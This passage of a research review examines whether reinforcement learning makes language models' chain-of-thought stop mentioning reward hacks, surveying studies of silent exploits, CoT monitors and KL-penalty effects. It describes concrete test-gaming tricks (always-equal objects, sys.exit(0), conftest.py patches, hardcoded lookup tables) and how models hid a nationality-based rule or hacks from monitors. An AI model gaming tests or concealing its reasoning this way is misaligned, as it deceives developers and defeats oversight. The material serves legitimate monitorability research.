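In these experiments, the researchers chose which reasoning steps to delete and supplied the correct answers as training targets. In some reinforcement learning runs, the reasoning got shorter without anyone deleting steps.

In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained small models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters) to read a mathematics question together with five answers from another model and give a final answer. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.05 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else. The reward did not depend on length, but responses quickly got shorter at all three model sizes. The models typically ended up filling the space for reasoning with the placeholder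 from their instructions, "reasoning process here". A variant trained without a reasoning section did only slightly worse.

Qi and colleagues think the reasoning was of little use because the candidate answers already contained the work. Their error analysis supports this. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the largest model got 93.3% right overall, and on 87.7% of all problems it did so by copying a correct candidate. The task is legitimate, but it resembles an exploit in which the prompt gives away the answer.

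The training method may also have favoured short responses. The paper's version of GRPO divides each response's update by its number of tokens, so each token in a short correct response is reinforced more strongly than each token in a long one. Training can therefore treat long and short responses differently even without a length reward.

In *Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, code and logic, using three training algorithms. The strict version of their format reward required a response to reason before answering, while the flexible version also accepted an answer alone. They describe no length reward. They report that every run with the flexible reward ended with the model giving only the answer.

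These models had not fully learned to do without the reasoning. The strict version is more accurate in 21 of the paper's 24 pairs of figures, and its average lead across all 24 is about 3.6 points. On GSM8K, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.4% with the strict reward and 85.5% with the flexible one. In the two-route model, training should favor reasoning that brings more reward and no penalty, so something must have penalized it. The format reward probably did, since a bare answer is easier to format correctly than a reasoned one. If format and correctness count equally, getting the longer format wrong four percentage points more often would cancel the gain in accuracy. Sanyal and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the format reward gives a simple, stable signal while the correctness reward is noisier.

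A separate experiment supports this. Models rewarded for three formats learned them in order from simplest to most complex. When each response could earn the reward for only one format and the three rewards were equal, the models always settled on the simplest. The effect has limits, though. According to the abstract, reasoning still disappears when the full format earns up to four times as much reward, but in the experiment with those rewards, the models began to learn the full format after about 150 to 200 steps.

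The model found the short format with a KL penalty weight of 0.1, but a weight of 0.3 kept its responses longer and its reward lower. In one run, the change came suddenly at around step 600, when the model moved sharply away from its reference model, its reward rose and its responses shortened. If reasoning about an exploit disappeared in this way, the transition could fall between checkpoints saved hundreds of steps apart.

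Outcome rewards don't always shorten reasoning. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), an instruction-tuned Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO and no compression term produced longer and longer responses until they hit the 4,096-token limit after about 200 steps.

Explicit length rewards shorten reasoning, but can shorten it too much. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) gives a bonus for short correct answers, and one run used 59% fewer tokens by step 1,200 while keeping accuracy at 84.4%. Adding even a small length penalty for wrong answers eventually made every run collapse, with very short reasoning and lower accuracy. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* also describes a collapse in which the model stopped reasoning and filled its response with repetition. The paper interprets this as evidence that problems of a given difficulty need a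 minimum number of written steps, and puts the limit on compression in its own runs at about 1.6-fold.

### Restoring informative traces

If compression removes information from a trace, further training may restore some of it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 200 steps with a penalty on the length of correct responses. They then trained it to write traces that carry more information about the output that follows.

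For each prompt, the model writes several traces, each followed by an output. A trace earns a reward if its output is more likely after it than after the other traces. Suppose there are four traces, and one output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average over all four is 0.3, so the output is three times as likely after its own trace as it is on average. The reward is the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, divided by the output's length. A further term penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

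Another language model scored the traces from 0 to 4 for how completely and clearly they gave the reasoning behind the output. The table shows the average scores before and after compression, the share of the drop in score that the extra training recovered, and the share of the shortening that remained afterward.

| Test set | Before compression | After compression | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
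|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

Compression caused only small losses. On GPQA-Diamond, it lowered the score by about 8%, and recovering 56.3% of that loss reduces it to about 3.66%. Compression also had little effect on how much the traces affected the final answers. Anwar and colleagues found that 41.9% of traces before compression and 37.4% after contained a passage that changed the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points, although the average trace had shrunk from 71 sentences to 24. The extra training brought the share back to 41.9%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily.

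They also tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack the tests it could see while hiding this from a monitor. Its traces had become uninformative because of pressure on the trace, not compression. Before the extra training, it hacked in 86.3% of attempts and the monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks. Afterward, it hacked in 26.6% of attempts and the monitor caught 37.4% of the hacks. Most of the improvement in its code came from writing different traces, and the original model would also have written correct code from those traces. The hacking therefore still depended on the trace.

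The method would probably help much less with a reflexive exploit. If the model writes the exploit with a probability of 0.9 whatever its trace contains, the exploit is equally likely after every trace, so the reward is zero. The penalty on changing what follows a trace also discourages the model from making the exploit depend on its reasoning again.

### From arithmetic to exploits

These experiments bear mainly on the compression hypothesis's second claim, that the model stops needing the trace. Staged removal and the parity proofs show that a model can use written steps to learn something it could not have learned directly, and later do it without them. But both use supervised training, with correct answers as targets and steadily shorter examples. Training on outcome reward provides neither, and a model that always writes its plan first gets little practice at acting without it.

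In the reinforcement learning runs, reasoning disappears from the text on ordinary tasks, which offers some support for the third claim, that the trace stops mentioning the exploit. The lower accuracy in Sanyal and colleagues' runs suggests that this can happen before the model can manage without the reasoning. None of the experiments supports the first claim, that models discover exploits by reasoning, and if a model finds an exploit without reasoning, there is no reasoning to compress.

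The limit on serial steps probably makes some exploits harder to internalize than others. A calculation in which every step needs the previous result may not fit into a fixed number of layers. The parity task fits because many of its products can be computed at once. In a search like o3's for the scorer's answer, each action depends on what the previous one returned, so a model will probably still need some written notes. The exit call should be easier to internalize than multiplying 12 by 34, though none of these experiments trained a model to use the exit call.

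## Training runs in which the exploit never appeared in the trace

An exploit can also be missing from the chain of thought from the start of training. Several research groups have trained models on shortcuts simple enough to use without working anything out, and in most of these runs the exploit never appeared in the trace.

### A loan rule that no trace gave as a reason

Arditi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to approve or reject applications for a $5,000 loan. Each application gave the person's age, gender, nationality, education, occupation, income and expenses. The prompt asked the model to assess whether the applicant was likely to repay, but the reward was for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American. Deciding by nationality therefore worked like an exploit, because it earned the reward without the assessment.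 The researchers ran GRPO for 300 steps with eight attempts per prompt. A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points, and correct formatting and a valid answer earned up to 0.5 each. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 42.8% of responses before training and 43.9% after, mostly where the model repeated the applicant's details. The model never gave nationality as a reason.

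Nationality still changed what the model wrote. In one test, researchers gave it two applications from a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090, identical except for his nationality. The model called the deficit a minor concern and predicted repayment when he was Canadian, but described financial strain and a high risk of default when he was American. Each trace looks reasonable alone, so a monitor that reads one trace at a time would miss the rule. Counting approvals by nationality would reveal it.

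The researchers attribute the exploit's absence from the trace to what the model wrote before reinforcement learning. A chat model trained to behave well almost never writes that it is approving someone for being Canadian, so there was no such sentence to reinforce.

They then tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income (income minus expenses). The model learned nearly all of them, including those based on reasons a loan officer could openly give. However, it rarely cited the deciding attribute as a reason, except when the rule was to approve applicants with positive net income. Mentions of gender rose from about 75% of responses to about 98%, but the model seldom gave it as a reason for the decision.

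### The correlation that predicts the change

The share of responses that gave the attribute as a reason did shift a little, rising for some rules and falling for others. To explain the direction, Arditi and colleagues went back to the untrained model and computed a correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each response: whether it used the attribute as a reason, and whether its recommendation matched the rule. The measure is the phi coefficient,

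$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\cdot}\,n_{0\cdot}\,n_{\cdot 1}\,n_{\cdot 0}}}$$

where $n_{11}$ counts responses that used the attribute and were correct, $n_{10}$ those that used it and were wrong, $n_{01}$ those that did not use it and were correct, and $n_{00}$ those that did neither. The terms under the root are the row and column totals. Suppose the untrained model uses the attribute in 40 of 200 responses and gets 30 of those right, while it gets 80 of the other 160 right. Then $\phi$ is about +0.20. If it gets only 10 of the 40 right, $\phi$ is about −0.20. Where the correlation was positive, training tended to increase the use of the attribute as a reason, and where it was negative, training tended to suppress it.

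An untrained model that mentions net income will usually treat a surplus as a point in the applicant's favour. Training reinforces such traces if the rule rewards a surplus, because they end in correct answers. If the rule rewards a deficit, they end in wrong answers, and *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that the traces that do better either ignore net income or play it down. Consistent with this, the trained model described a surplus of $90 as so small that the applicant might struggle to make payments, and a deficit of $940 as "not significant". The judge, a language model, counted many of these passages as honest uses of net income because it read one response at a time and could not compare them. The measured rates therefore probably overstate how open the traces were.

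The starting model also seems to influence which exploit a run finds first. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO against language-model judges that had known flaws. Measurements taken before training, of how often the model already tried each loophole and how often the judge let it through, predicted which loophole the model would exploit first. In four further runs where a rule blocked one loophole, predictions recorded in advance were correct three times, while predictions from the judge's error rate alone were never correct. The paper did not examine traces, but it notes that on hard prompts an exploit is often the only rewarded attempt in its group, which gives it a large advantage. If the trace of that first rewarded attempt doesn't mention the exploit, the update reinforces the omission along with the exploit.

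### Whether the loan model needed its trace

Two tests of the loan model seem to give conflicting results. In the first, Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses whose traces did not mention nationality, changed the nationality in the prompt but kept the trace, and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same, so the model was mostly following its trace and not the prompt.

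The second test checked a prediction by the vestigial-reasoning essay's author that the model would do well with no trace. Arditi ran it by forcing the response to begin at the recommendation. Agreement with the nationality rule was 99.5% with a trace. Without one, it was 73.6% under the original prompt and 81.3% under a prompt that no longer asked for an analysis. The essay concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and that the model can do the work internally "most of the time".

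That is somewhat generous. Half of the applicants were Canadian, so a model that ignored nationality would score about 50%. If the model applied the rule in some cases and guessed in the rest, scores of 73.6% and 81.3% mean that it applied the rule about 47% and 63% of the time. With a trace, it scored 99%. The trace dependence is 18 to 26 percentage points, which is too large for the behaviour to count as fully reflexive. The essay attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format, since the model had never practised answering without a trace. A better-matched prompt raised the score by almost eight points, which suggests that this is part of the explanation, but the direct route from prompt to answer may also never have been fully trained.

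The two results are compatible because they concern different situations. When a trace is present, it usually ends with a near-verdict, such as a remark that the applicant is likely to repay, and the easiest way for the model to write its recommendation is to copy that verdict. Without a trace, the model has to rely on nationality, which it can do much of the time. Training would naturally produce this combination, because the direct link from prompt to answer strengthens slowly once the trace nearly determines the recommendation.

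In the comments under the loan study, one reader objected to the first test on similar grounds. On this reader's account, the model has decided before it starts writing, and the trace is a convenient store for the decision. Swapping the nationality halfway creates a situation that never came up in training. The reader suggested letting the model continue reasoning after the swap, to see whether it would recover. One of the researchers tried this, and then also deleted half of the trace:

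| What the researchers kept after swapping the nationality | Recommendation unchanged | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|---|
| The full trace, closed, so that the model had to answer | about 85% | about 15% |
| The full trace, left open, so that the model could add to it | 75% | 25% |
| The first half of the trace (about 150 of 300 tokens), left open | about 37% | about 63% |

The original recommendations almost always matched the original nationality, so a changed recommendation nearly always matches the new nationality. In one case, the model added a sentence saying that the income was relatively high after all, and switched from rejecting to accepting. So nationality keeps influencing the text as the model writes, and the effects accumulate in the trace.

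The reader also predicted that, with longer training or noisier traces, the model would stop relying on the trace and learn to look only at the one word in the prompt that matters, because that word never fails and a trace can occasionally mislead. This is a version of the compression hypothesis for a rule that the trace never stated. No one in the thread reported testing the prediction with a longer run. The two-route argument gives some reason to doubt it, because at 99.5% accuracy the model has very few failures left to learn from through the outcome reward.

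Researchers also disagree about what to call the traces. Arditi and colleagues compare them to hidden codes and cite an earlier loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model had to rewrite each application without mentioning nationality and then decide from the rewritten version. That model learned to write flattering descriptions for one nationality and unflattering ones for the other. The vestigial-reasoning essay argues that the loan traces don't hide any reasoning, and describes a telltale tone as internal reasoning "with extra steps". For a monitor, it matters more that rewording the traces probably wouldn't change the decision, because the signal is the verdict itself, not unusual wording.

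### Hints, leaked answers and lookup tables

Other runs, with less stigmatized shortcuts, gave much the same result. The model's silence about the loan rule might otherwise have been a special case, because a chat model would avoid stating that rule.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained a small model (Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters) on arithmetic problems that came with a guess attributed to a Stanford professor. The guess was right 75% of the time, so copying it was a shortcut to about 75% accuracy. Under ordinary GRPO, the model increasingly copied wrong guesses, while its traces mentioned the guess rarely and erratically. The researchers also changed the guess in either the prompt or the trace and measured how much each change shifted the probabilities of the final answer. As training went on, changes to the prompt had more effect and changes to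 the trace had less. The direct influence of the prompt on the answer therefore grew without an earlier period in which the traces explained the shortcut.

The same paper describes an exploit closer to the ones developers worry about. Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters received a faulty program and a set of visible tests, and earned reward by returning a program that passed the tests. They soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but the smaller model's pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at around 32%. The difference came largely from lookup tables that listed the test inputs with their expected outputs. Ordinary training almost never produced a trace that contained the table. In one example, the trace made generic remarks about empty lists and invalid input, and the answer then hardcoded all eight visible tests. The program in that example included a comment telling the model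 not to hardcode the test inputs, which may have made an open plan to do so unlikely from the start.

This run may not have been silent throughout. In an appendix, Jia and colleagues used a language model to judge whether traces revealed the shortcut, and found that the ordinary run "rapidly loses transparency", even among attempts that hacked. So some early traces did reveal it. Compression predicts that the verbalization rate will fall as the exploit rate rises, and the run had no KL or length penalty that could explain the fall. But the rate can also fall without any reasoning being internalized, if silent hacks spread faster than stated ones. Suppose that early in training 10 attempts in 1,000 hack and 5 of them state the exploit, and that later 600 hack and 6 state it. The verbalization rate drops from 50% to 1%, although the model states the exploit about as often as before. Telling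 compression apart from a spread of silent hacks would require knowing whether the early hacks depended on their traces.

Another experiment in the paper shows that a model can become less likely to disclose a shortcut even if it never practiced using it. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems without hints, and tested it during training by inserting wrong hints. Among the answers that followed a hint, the share whose traces acknowledged it fell as training continued. Because training never rewarded the model for following a hint, repetition cannot explain the decline. Ordinary reinforcement learning seems to have made the traces less informative about hints in general. A researcher who sees a model mention an exploit less often would need a comparison like this one before attributing the change to repetition.

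In the paper's most effective remedy, CoT Gradient, the model learns only from token positions inside the trace, so rewarded answer tokens no longer directly strengthen their own connections to the prompt. In the code task, lookup tables spread just as before, but the traces now contained them. This suggests that learning at the answer tokens lets an exploit grow outside the trace. A narrower method, which blocks the training signal only where answer tokens attend to the prompt, worked on arithmetic but left the code exploits out of the trace, so that connection can't be the only one involved.

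Telling a model to disclose cheating does not seem to help much. In one of Wang and colleagues' coding setups, the prompt contained a solution and told the model not to cheat, and to say so if it did. A 3-billion-parameter model was already using the leaked solution at the earliest checkpoints they tested. A monitor reading its traces had an F1 score below 0.1, where 1 means no missed cases or false alarms. In a setup that rewarded any program containing the word "else", a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped writing traces.

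### A trained habit of disclosure

All of these models were initially unlikely to state the shortcut. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked what happens if a model tends to state it before reinforcement learning begins.

Turpin and colleagues' environments follow an earlier Anthropic paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), which trained models on multiple-choice questions with a flawed reward function that sometimes rewarded wrong answers. A cue in the prompt indicated which wrong answer would be rewarded. In Turpin and colleagues' summary of that paper, the models learned to exploit the cues systematically but seldom said so. The vestigial-reasoning essay adds that outcome reward slightly raised the share of traces that mentioned a leaked answer, and that the share soon levelled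 off.

Turpin and colleagues used seven cues with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, including a sentence reporting a Stanford professor's opinion, a line of metadata containing the answer, and a small validation function that checked for a particular letter. Their method, verbalization fine-tuning, starts by finding questions where a cue changed the model's answer but the trace didn't mention its influence. Another language model then makes small edits to the reasoning so that it explicitly attributes the answer to the cue, and Llama trains on the edited versions. The researchers did this for two of the cues and kept the other five for testing.

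Reinforcement learning came next. On 90% of the questions the reward went to the cued wrong answer, and on the rest it went to the correct one. The main measure is the share of responses that exploit the cue without saying so:

$$\text{undetected exploitation} = (1 - \text{verbalization rate}) \times \text{exploit rate}$$

The table gives averages over the five test cues. Consistency training, the second comparison, teaches a model to ignore cues before reinforcement learning starts.

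| Starting model | Verbalization rate before RL | Verbalization rate after RL | Undetected exploitation after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| After consistency training | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| After verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up exploiting the cues at least 99% of the time, so the differences in the last column come almost entirely from how often the traces mentioned the exploit.

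The third row is a problem for a strong form of the compression hypothesis. According to the researchers, the cues were simple enough for the models to exploit without reasoning in the trace. Each training step had 256 prompts with eight attempts each, so by the evaluated checkpoint, step 100, the model had made about 205,000 attempts, some 184,000 of them with a cue. By then it was probably getting reward for an openly stated exploit many times per step, yet the statements became more common instead of dying out. In a second experiment, which left three cues out of the reinforcement learning, the model still stated their influence 74% of the time.

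The likely reason is the correlation that Arditi and colleagues found: a trace that mentions the cue nearly always goes on to the cued answer, which is rewarded, while a trace that works through the question honestly tends to reach the unrewarded correct answer. The ordinary model's few mentions of the cue should have had the same advantage, yet they barely spread. Their low starting rate explains part of this, because the push in the two-route model is strongest when both routes are common. But moving from 43% to 94% in that model takes about five times as much total push as moving from 8% to 11%, and the runs were equally long. Fine-tuning therefore probably also made stating the cue a more reliable route to the cued answer, at least while the silent route was still weak.

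The disclosures became less complete during reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning, many traces named both the cued answer and the answer that the question itself pointed to. After reinforcement learning, most named only the cued answer, in sentences such as "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." The reward didn't require the model to name the other answer. A reader could still see that the model had used a hint, which is what the verbalization rate measures, but could no longer see what it would have answered otherwise. It is unclear whether the remaining sentence would also have disappeared in a run ten times as long, or whether it had settled into a fixed formula. The researchers did not test whether the model still exploited the cues when it could not write a trace, so the disclosures could still have contributed to the exploit or could have been left over from earlier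 training.

### The missing verbalized stage

Most of these runs cannot show compression, because they had no early stage in which the trace worked out the exploit. Nationality never appeared as a reason in the loan model's trace, Llama's trace disclosed only 8% of its exploits at first, and the professor's guess appeared only erratically in the arithmetic model's trace. The runs show that outcome reward can produce an exploit that is missing from the trace without compression, so its absence late in training is weak evidence that the model once reasoned about it. They provide much less evidence about whether an exploit that began in the trace would later disappear from it.

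The fine-tuned Llama model did have a verbalized stage, but only because supervised training had taught it to report the cue. It had not needed to work anything out, so the persistence of this verbalization is evidence about how outcome reward affects a learned habit of reporting. The result may not carry over to reasoning that a model used to find an exploit. That reasoning could be more likely to shrink, because it uses more tokens, or less likely, because the exploit may fail without it.

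The closest case to the missing stage is in an appendix by Wang and colleagues. They made a leaked answer harder to use by replacing it with a calculation of one to three steps, such as 3×3+3 for 12. A 7-billion-parameter model took longer to learn the harder versions but reached a reward close to 1 on all of them. A 72-billion-parameter monitor missed the exploit when the answer was given directly but caught it when the answer had to be calculated, because the model wrote the calculation in its trace. So an exploit can be close to saturation and still appear in the trace if it needs even a few steps of arithmetic. This fits the expectation that exploits requiring more sequential steps are harder to internalize, although models trained by removing their written reasoning in stages have learned to do longer calculations silently. Wang and colleagues tested the models once they had learned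 to hack. They did not continue the runs to see whether the written calculation would shorten or vanish, and did not report whether the models could still use the hint without writing it out.

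## Training runs that followed the exploit and the trace step by step

To see whether reinforcement compresses the reasoning behind an exploit, researchers have to record exploits and traces at many steps of the same run. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly for the period when the exploit was still spreading.

### Olmo and GPT-OSS under a KL penalty

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, set out to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. In that study, a model learned reward hacks in Anthropic's production coding environments and then misbehaved on unrelated tests. Outsiders can't inspect that model or its training, so the AISI team used the open-weight models Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion).

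The environment had the same three gaps as Anthropic's. A program could return an object that always compares as equal, call `sys.exit(0)`, or add a `conftest.py` file, which Python's test tool loads automatically, to change the test report to "passed". The team kept only programming problems that the models could solve less than 2% of the time, so hacking was almost the only way to earn the main reward.

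None of the models had to invent these exploits. In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In another, the team first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that described the exploits, and then left the exploits out of the prompt. Both Olmo models learned to hack in the second version, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The runs therefore show only what happens to the trace as a known exploit becomes more common.

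Golechha and colleagues plotted the hacking rate at each step together with the share of traces that matched a list of hacking-related terms. They compared KL penalty weights of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and models learned to hack in nearly all prompted runs. In Olmo-7B, hacking rates were similar at weights of 0 and 0.02, but the trace did not match the program much more often at 0.02. At that weight, while the model was learning to hack, it still tried to solve the problem in its trace but then submitted a hack, even though the system prompt stressed that the reasoning must match the output.

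The traces seem to have omitted the exploit from the start. The team describes no run in which traces first stated the exploit and later stopped while hacking continued.

The team accidentally ran a version that combined the synthetic documents with the descriptions in the prompt. Mentions of hacking rose with hacking in Olmo-7B and both GPT-OSS models, but Olmo-32B hacked without mentioning it. The team had set the KL weight to zero for its document-trained models, so this run probably had no penalty either. If so, something other than the KL penalty can also keep the exploit out of the trace.

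### The KL penalty as a reward on each token

The KL penalty looks like a term that keeps the model close to its starting point and has nothing to do with what the trace says. Written out, it is a reward on every token, including those in the trace. Training with a penalty of weight $\beta$ maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[R - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}\right]$$

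where $R$ is the outcome reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. Differentiating the logarithm inside the average adds a term, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)]$, but it is zero because the probabilities of all possible next tokens always sum to one. The update is therefore the same as if each token earned its own extra reward:

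$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

If both models give a token the same probability, the penalty is zero. If the trained model gives it a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.001, the logarithm of the ratio is about 6.2, and at $\beta = 0.02$ the penalty is about 0.12. In the AISI runs, the reward for passing the tests was 4.

Now compare two attempts that submit the same exploit and earn the same outcome reward. One states the plan in its trace and the other writes an ordinary attempt at the problem. The numbers here are invented:

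| | Sum of log-ratios in the trace | Sum of log-ratios in the program | Cost at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the exploit | 30 | 4 | 0.68 |
| Does not state it | 5 | 14 | 0.38 |

The silent attempt has a larger penalty on its program but a smaller one on its trace, which gives it a net advantage of 0.30. That is 7.5% of the reward for passing, more than the 5% penalty that was enough to favour direct action in the two-route model. If the unannounced exploit had diverged from the reference model by 40 instead of 14, the attempt that stated the exploit would have had the advantage, by 0.22. Which attempt is favoured depends on whether the trace or the program is less likely under the reference model.

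In follow-up runs, the AISI team measured the two parts separately. The KL divergence on the reasoning tokens was much lower in the model that hacked silently than in one also trained to keep its reasoning consistent with its program. A commenter who worked through the same comparison concluded that unannounced hacks probably incurred a smaller KL penalty than stated plans in these runs. The penalty was only about 2–3% of the total loss, but near saturation even a small term can determine which kind of trace becomes more common.

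If this explanation were complete, removing the penalty from the trace but keeping it on the program should make nearly all traces state the exploit. When the team tried this, the rate of mismatched traces fell by only about half. The same commenter noted that the comparison of penalties doesn't explain the remainder. The same weights write both parts of the response, so keeping the program close to the reference model may also keep the trace close to it. Another possible reason is that training implementations often apply the KL term to each token separately, so a trace gets no credit for making the exploit less surprising when it appears in the program.

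### How far the KL result generalises

The follow-up runs repeated the Olmo-32B experiment with three random seeds and got the same result each time. Qwen-2.5-32B's traces, however, often omitted the hacks even without a KL penalty, and with the penalty this mismatch rose to nearly 100%. The team suspects that Qwen's earlier training on correct solutions to similar problems made honest-looking reasoning its default. The loan model's omission of nationality has a similar explanation.

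The KL penalty therefore increases silence but isn't necessary for it. The team expects the penalty to have this effect only for exploits that the model can use without reasoning. If an exploit requires reasoning, traces that work it out should earn enough extra reward to outweigh the penalty. To check how common exploits that need no reasoning might be, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini several test environments with known exploits. The models could almost always come up with the exploits without reasoning, although the team says the models would not usually use them.

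That result weakens the first step of the compression hypothesis, because if a model can find an exploit without a trace, any reasoning it writes about the exploit is optional from the beginning. But the experiment tested what the models could do without a trace, and a model that has one may still use it to find the exploit. The models may also have seen similar exploits in their training text.

The team also easily got the models to state the exploit again, by subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the trace and program did not match, compared with a reward of 4 for a successful hack. Open hackers, whether trained without a KL penalty or with this extra term, behaved worse than silent hackers on unrelated misalignment tests. Golechha and colleagues had suggested that silent hacking might reflect memorisation of the exploit, which would make it a habit, whereas open hacking would involve something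 closer to a motive. However, nobody tested whether either model still hacked with its traces removed.

The measurements have weaknesses too. A keyword search can miss a trace that describes an always-equal class without using any suspicious word. The follow-up used a language model as the judge instead, and a commenter asked whether anyone had compared its labels with human ones, since indirect mentions are hard to judge. The mismatch rate also counts traces that discuss hacking before an honest answer, so it isn't one minus the verbalization rate. GPT-OSS had learned to write two reasoning traces in a row and describe the hack in only one, so a monitor that read only the other would have missed it.

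Another group tested whether this training made traces less informative in general. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) gave the AISI team's released checkpoints coding prompts containing a nudge unrelated to the trained exploits. For Olmo, the share of influenced responses that a monitor caught fell from 75% before reinforcement learning to 25% at step 1,200. For GPT-OSS, it stayed between 88% and 94%. The paper calls these results illustrative because there were few checkpoints and few samples for each. The nudge also influenced Olmo less often as training went on, falling from 41% of cases to 22%, so the later detection rate rests on fewer examples. Olmo's drop in detection resembles the decline in Jia and colleagues' Qwen model, which acknowledged hints less often after training without hints.

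### Silent exploits with no penalty on the trace

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ran the closest experiment to a test of outcome reward alone. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one with a correct reward and one with a faulty reward. The objective that they give has no KL or length term. They used GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters and a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model from NVIDIA, with three seeds for each of three tasks:

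| Task | What the prompt asked for | What the faulty reward paid for | Hack rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A response within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% |
| Judging | Fair preference scores for two equally good responses | Favouring the response from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude | 93–100% |
| Coding | A correct program | Passing some of the ten tests but not all of them | 59–67% |

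Models trained with the correct reward almost never behaved this way on the first two tasks and did so 11–15% of the time on coding. A monitor that read the traces of the faulty-reward models caught only 18% of the hacks on average, and monitorability stayed low as the hack rate rose. On the length task, models wrote responses up to three times the limit after traces that mostly discussed staying within it. On the judging task, traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. A stronger monitor helped only a little, because most traces contained no sign of the hack.

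Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that models reason about what the prompt contains, and the prompt never mentioned the rewarded behaviour. The same tendency may be why the AISI traces were more open without a KL penalty. Many of the AISI prompts described the exploits, so an ordinary discussion of the prompt would often mention them.

Some of the coding runs look more like compression. In certain seeds, the GPT-OSS traces shrank to short phrases such as "Output code". In others, they stayed long and included a draft of the program, which the monitor could check. Short traces would be expected if a model had compressed its reasoning about the exploit, but a model that never stated the exploit could also produce them if reasoning about the program brought no extra reward. The models in Qi and colleagues' answer-selection task also dropped their reasoning when it was of little use.

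Yan and Hewitt also gave the trained models' traces to the untrained starting model and had it write the final response. On the length task, the untrained model then often exceeded the limit too, because the traces listed many topics to cover. On the judging task, it copied the biased score that many traces ended with. A trace can therefore pass on an exploit without stating it or using a private code, so a trace that doesn't mention the exploit is weaker evidence of a reflex. The trained length model may still have needed its list of topics to exceed the limit, but the test shows only that the list was enough for the untrained model.

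To make the traces more open, Yan and Hewitt had a language model study attempts from the run and guess what the reward favoured. They then trained a fresh copy, which wrote half of its attempts with this description in the prompt, and removed the description from the training examples. The monitor caught 85% of hacks, up from 18%, and traces contained statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution." The average hack rate was 79%, compared with 87% before. At the end of training, the model both used the exploit and stated it, as did the Llama models that Turpin and colleagues taught to disclose cues. But the method deliberately ties the exploit to its statement, so it cannot show whether a plan that arose without help would persist.

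### Reasoning that grew more explicit

Beigi and colleagues tracked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model in more detail than either of these groups. The share of tests its programs passed rose to 86% on an incomplete set of tests. On the complete set, it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12% as hacking took over.

At each checkpoint, the researchers measured what the model could recognise in two ways. Judges scored the trace of each training attempt, and the researchers asked the model directly whether fixed solutions were correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept them, and whether some mechanism could let them pass without solving the task. On the direct questions, the measure of correctness judgements crossed its threshold at about step 27, predictions about the tests at step 47, and descriptions of the mechanism at step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack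 rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began at step 164. It would begin later under the stricter definition in *SimHack*.

The onset at step 103 comes from answers to questions, not from traces, so it does not establish that the model reasoned about exploits for sixty steps before it began to use them. Explaining how a given program fools the tests is also easier than inventing such a program. The model had returned an always-equal object at step 40, about sixty steps before this onset.

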